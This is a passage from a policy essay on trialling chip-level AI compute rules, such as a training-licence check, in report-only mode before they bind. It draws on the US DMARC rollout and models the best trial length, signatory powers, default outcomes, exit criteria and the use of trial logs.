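| 15 December 2017, then every 30 days | Report progress to DHS |
| 15 January 2018 | Have at least `p=none`, with an address for reports |
| 16 October 2018 | Have `p=reject` |

The guidance calls `p=none` a temporary setting. Once DHS had set up an address for reports, agencies also had to send copies of theirs there, so someone outside the agency could see what was failing.

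Agencies adopted DMARC quickly. About 20% had it in any form when the directive came out, according to Federal News Network (2018). SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) gives counts from three security companies. At the deadline, Agari found `p=reject` on 851 of 1,144 domains (74%), and Proofpoint found that just over 60% of 1,311 domains complied. Valimail had found half of 1,315 compliant a week earlier. The companies tracked different domains, and Proofpoint also checked the lists of permitted machines. A DHS official's figure of 87%, in MeriTalk (2018), is higher because it counts any DMARC policy, including `p=none`.

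eWeek, a technology magazine, reported that an agency could also comply by giving DHS a plan, but the directive required both the plan and the switch to `p=reject`. Most of the late agencies seem to have caught up. Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, puts adherence at over 99%, though this is a second-hand figure in a paper about Chile.

The easiest domains complied first. Of the domains that Valimail found compliant, 63% didn't send email, so `p=reject` had no real messages to block. Of the 278 domains that Agari found with no policy or only `p=none`, 250 were in use for email. Compliance with a chip rule might likewise come quickly at clusters too small for the rule to affect, and only after long delays at the few that run huge jobs.

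The deadline evidently helped, but unlike most chip owners, agencies have to obey DHS. The compliance figures also count domains, so they don't show how much genuine mail the agencies lost. An agency that switched to `p=reject` on the last day without reading any reports would still count as compliant.

CISA's guidance does include a way to limit the damage. It reproduces a 13-step schedule from Google in which the owner monitors everything, then quarantines 1% of failing messages, then 5%, and so on until it rejects them all. With a similar schedule for chips, the system would have to make one choice for each job about whether to enforce the licence rule. If each chip enforced the rule with a 1% chance, about 100 chips in a wrongly flagged 10,000-chip job would withhold their keys, and the job would almost certainly fail. The system should also base the choice on something fixed, such as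 the developer's identity, or a developer could keep restarting a blocked job until it got through.

### How many days is a trial worth?

DHS gave every agency the same year. A better deadline would depend on what the trial is likely to find and what the delay costs. A simple model needs four numbers:

- *q* is the chance that the rule has a serious fault.
- *L* is the loss if a faulty rule becomes binding.
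- *h* is the harm done each day that the rule isn't enforced.
- τ (tau) measures how slowly a trial finds faults. If there is a fault, a trial of *T* days finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*T*/τ), which is 63% after τ days and 95% after three times as long.

The expected cost of a trial is the loss from a fault that it misses plus the harm from waiting:

*qL*e^(−*T*/τ) + *hT*

Another day of testing costs *h* and reduces the expected loss by about (*qL*/τ)e^(−*T*/τ). The trial should stop when these amounts are equal, which gives the best length:

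*T*\* = τ ln(*qL*/(*h*τ))

If the result is negative, even the first day costs more than it saves, and *T*\* is zero.

Suppose the rule has a 10% chance of a serious fault, a faulty rule would cost $1 billion, waiting costs $1 million a day, and τ is 10 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give a *T*\* of about 23 days:

| Length of trial | Expected loss from a missed fault | Harm from waiting | Total |
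|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 10 days | $37 million | $10 million | $47 million |
| 23 days | $10 million | $23 million | $33 million |
| 90 days | $0.01 million | $90 million | $90 million |

A 90-day trial would be almost as costly as no trial. If waiting cost $10 million a day instead, *T*\* would be zero, because the first day of testing would save no more than it cost.

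Nobody would know τ for a new kind of rule, but with the other numbers as above, the best length *T*\* is at most about 37 days for any τ. A trial that finds faults very slowly isn't worth running for long, and at a τ of 100 days it isn't worth running at all.

The model assumes that any fault will show up eventually. Some never will in report-only mode, such as a halt that fails to release the chips afterwards. If a share *u* of the possible faults is of this kind, the trial can only reduce the rest of the risk, and the formula becomes:

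*T*\* = τ ln((1 − *u*)*qL*/(*h*τ))

With *u* at one half, the best trial length falls from 23 days to 16, and with *u* at 90% it falls to zero. A shorter trial doesn't mean the rule is safer, because with *u* at one half, $50 million of the expected loss remains however long the trial lasts. Rule-makers can reduce that loss only by other means, such as deliberately causing failures on a test cluster or having a quick way to suspend the rule.

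The model also assumes that engineers can correct a fault immediately and that everyone agrees on *L* and *h*. An owner pays for its own idle chips but bears little of the harm from unlicensed training, so it might treat *h* as almost zero, which makes *T*\* extremely long. This may be roughly what has happened with `p=none`. A regulator that is blamed for every unlicensed job but doesn't pay for idle chips might treat *L* as zero and skip the trial.

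### Rules that can't wait for a trial

Dalrymple suggests that chips might accept new policies as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe. With τ at 10 days, a ten-minute trial would have only a 0.07% chance of finding a fault. The harm from waiting could also be far more than $10 million a day, in which case the model would set the trial length to zero.

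Rule-makers could, however, run the trial before an emergency. They could write a rule that halts any job above a certain size unless it is on an approved list, and leave the rule in report-only mode for months, since waiting does almost no harm when there is no emergency. When an emergency came, they would fill in the size and the list, run those settings over the previous day's logs to see which jobs the rule would have stopped, and sign the completed rule. This would help only with the kinds of emergency that somebody had foreseen.

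A fast channel for updates would also let rule-makers withdraw a bad rule quickly. If that cut the loss from a faulty rule to $100 million, *T*\* in the main example would fall from 23 days to zero, even though the rule wasn't urgent. But the signatories may be much slower than the channel, and chips that the faulty rule has halted must still be able to receive the correction.

An emergency rule should expire within a few days unless the signatories renew it. CISA's emergency directives are a partial precedent, since under US law they should last for the shortest time possible, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. CISA closed those ten after reviewing all its active directives, which suggests they hadn't expired automatically. A chip rule could expire automatically because the signed file would contain its expiry date.

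### Who should have the power to bind a rule?

The chip's owner knows its own work best and could undo a mistake in minutes. This makes it a good choice to decide when a rule becomes binding if it adopts the rule voluntarily, for instance to prove to customers that it keeps a safety promise, but a poor choice if the rule is meant to restrain it.

A chipmaker such as Nvidia would see faults across many customers, and its engineers could probably correct them faster than anyone else. But it sells chips to the companies the rule would restrict, so it has a reason to delay making the rule binding. Foreign governments might also doubt that a company under another state's laws would treat their chips fairly.

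A regulator can consider harm to people who own no chips, and it can set a deadline and demand progress reports, as DHS did. But it usually has no power abroad, and it doesn't lose money when chips sit idle. Requiring it to publish the trial results before making a rule binding would give chip owners a chance to object.

A quorum of states would be the hardest to abuse and probably the slowest. Aarne and Petrie mainly consider a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign every change. Each could veto a rule aimed at its own chips, but the member least worried about risk would then decide how strict the rules can be. Under *k*-of-*n* voting, one reluctant state couldn't block everything, but the others could combine to slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Any state with more than *n* − *k* votes would still have a veto, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist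 on one.

A trial could make this kind of abuse easier to spot. If nearly all the would-block events came from one country's chips, everybody could see it before the rule took effect. But that country might be the only one breaking a fair rule, so the signatories would also have to look at the causes.

States could also limit in advance which rules they can later make binding. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter limit called a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Under a ratchet, owners would not have to worry about new restrictions, but testing a new restriction would be pointless because it could never become binding. Dalrymple also wants the quorum to be able to change its own membership, so that a scheme started by one or two states could grow.

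For rules that restrain owners across borders, a quorum seems the least bad choice, as long as suspending a new rule is easier than making it binding. For example, making a rule binding might take seven of nine signatures, while any three signatories could return it to report-only mode for up to a week during its first month. Aarne and Petrie warn of a related loophole, in which one state agrees to a stricter update and then secretly extends the old one for its own data centres. A suspension would therefore have to be public and apply to every chip. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that signatories keep their keys in devices that number each signature, which might prevent a secret second version, but they leave the details to further research.

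### When the end date arrives without a decision

Suppose the trial of the licence rule ends on 29 August and the signatories haven't agreed what to do. The result depends on the default they chose at the start:

| Default | If the rule is faulty | If the rule is sound but one signatory with a veto stalls |
|---|---|---|
| The rule binds | Lawful jobs stop | The rule takes effect anyway |
| The rule lapses | No jobs stop | The rule never takes effect |
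| The trial is extended | No jobs stop, and reviewers get more data | The trial continues for as long as the signatory likes |

Making a rule bind automatically on a set date prevents the trial from continuing indefinitely, as has happened at many domains that use DMARC's `p=none` setting. It also gives owners a reason to investigate false positives early, since they know when their jobs could stop. But, as with Google's quotas, the rule takes effect even if nobody has read the log.

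If the rule lapses by default, nobody's work stops without a deliberate decision, but a state can defeat the rule by doing nothing, which is easier than defending a veto in public. An extension is sensible when a fault turns up in the last week, but if signatories can extend the trial without limit, they may never have to decide.

Most chip rules should probably lapse by default, because a mistaken halt could be very expensive, while signatories can propose a lapsed rule again. The signatories could allow one extension of up to 30 days, but only for a reason given in writing, such as a late correction.

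Signatories could also prevent stalling by signing the binding version before the trial starts. The chips would accept it only if independent reviewers also signed it to confirm that the trial had met its criteria. A state then couldn't back out just because the trial showed that the rule would catch its own developers. But any correction to the code would change the file and invalidate the advance signatures, so this would work best for a second trial, after engineers had fixed the main faults.

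### Writing the exit criteria first

People who already know the results of a trial can usually find a standard that suits them. In the earlier 30-day example, the licence rule wrongly flagged four of 39 licensed jobs. A supporter could say that engineers had since corrected both causes, and an opponent could say that the rule would have stopped one lawful job in ten. Both would be right, so the signatories should agree on the criteria before the trial and publish them. For the licence rule, they might require the following, though the numbers are only suggestions:

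- The rule has run on at least 95% of the fleet and checked at least 100 jobs of more than 5,000 chips, with licences from every authority that issues them.
- Reviewers have traced at least 95% of the would-block events to a cause, and engineers have corrected every known cause of false positives.
- The share of lawful jobs wrongly flagged is below an agreed limit, with a margin for chance.
- The rule has caught an agreed share of the violations that inspectors planted.
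- On a test cluster, a binding copy has stopped an unlicensed job and let it resume once a valid licence arrived.
- The final version has run for at least 14 days without changes.
- Enough signatories to suspend the rule are on call, and they have practised doing it.

Some of these will conflict with the best length in the model. A fleet that starts 40 large jobs a month would need 75 days to reach 100, more than three times the 23 days in the example. Replaying recorded jobs could supply some of the 100. Otherwise the signatories have to choose between less evidence and a longer wait, and it is better to debate that choice before anyone knows whom the rule would stop.

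The criteria should also specify when the signatories will drop the rule, for instance if it would still stop lawful jobs after three corrections. Changing the criteria during the trial should require as many signatures as making the rule binding. If it required fewer, a small group could lower the standard until the rule passed.

### Can trial logs be used for punishment?

In the same 30-day example, the log also contained one job that really had no licence. The job was legal because the rule wasn't yet binding, but a regulator might still want to penalise the developer.

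A penalty would discourage owners from using the trial to practise evasion. But it would in effect make the rule binding before anybody knew whether it worked, and it would penalise some owners for false positives. It would also give owners more reason to distort the results.

It would be fairer to promise that nobody will be punished for a would-block event. The promise should cover indirect penalties, such as refusing the developer's next licence. A regulator could still ask why the job had no licence, since the answer might reveal a fault in the licensing process. Owners would remain liable for lying about their work, tampering with the log, and breaking rules that were already binding.

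That last exception is awkward because a trial log might contain evidence of an older offence, such as using smuggled chips. If investigators could never see the log, a smuggler could use the trial to conceal that evidence, but if they could search it freely, every owner would treat it as a police file. A reasonable compromise would be to require investigators to get a court order to see the log in a particular case, based on evidence from outside the trial.

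Owners may not believe the promise, because one agency's assurance might not bind another agency or a court, and a rival state could ignore it. Technical limits would be more convincing. Besides keeping the detailed records at the owner's site, the chips could delete them on a fixed date, once reviewers had finished checking the owners' statements.

A log might also reveal an immediate danger, such as a huge training run that nobody had declared. The signatories could then stop it with an emergency rule, which would need the usual number of signatures. The developer would lose the training run but face no penalty for having started it.
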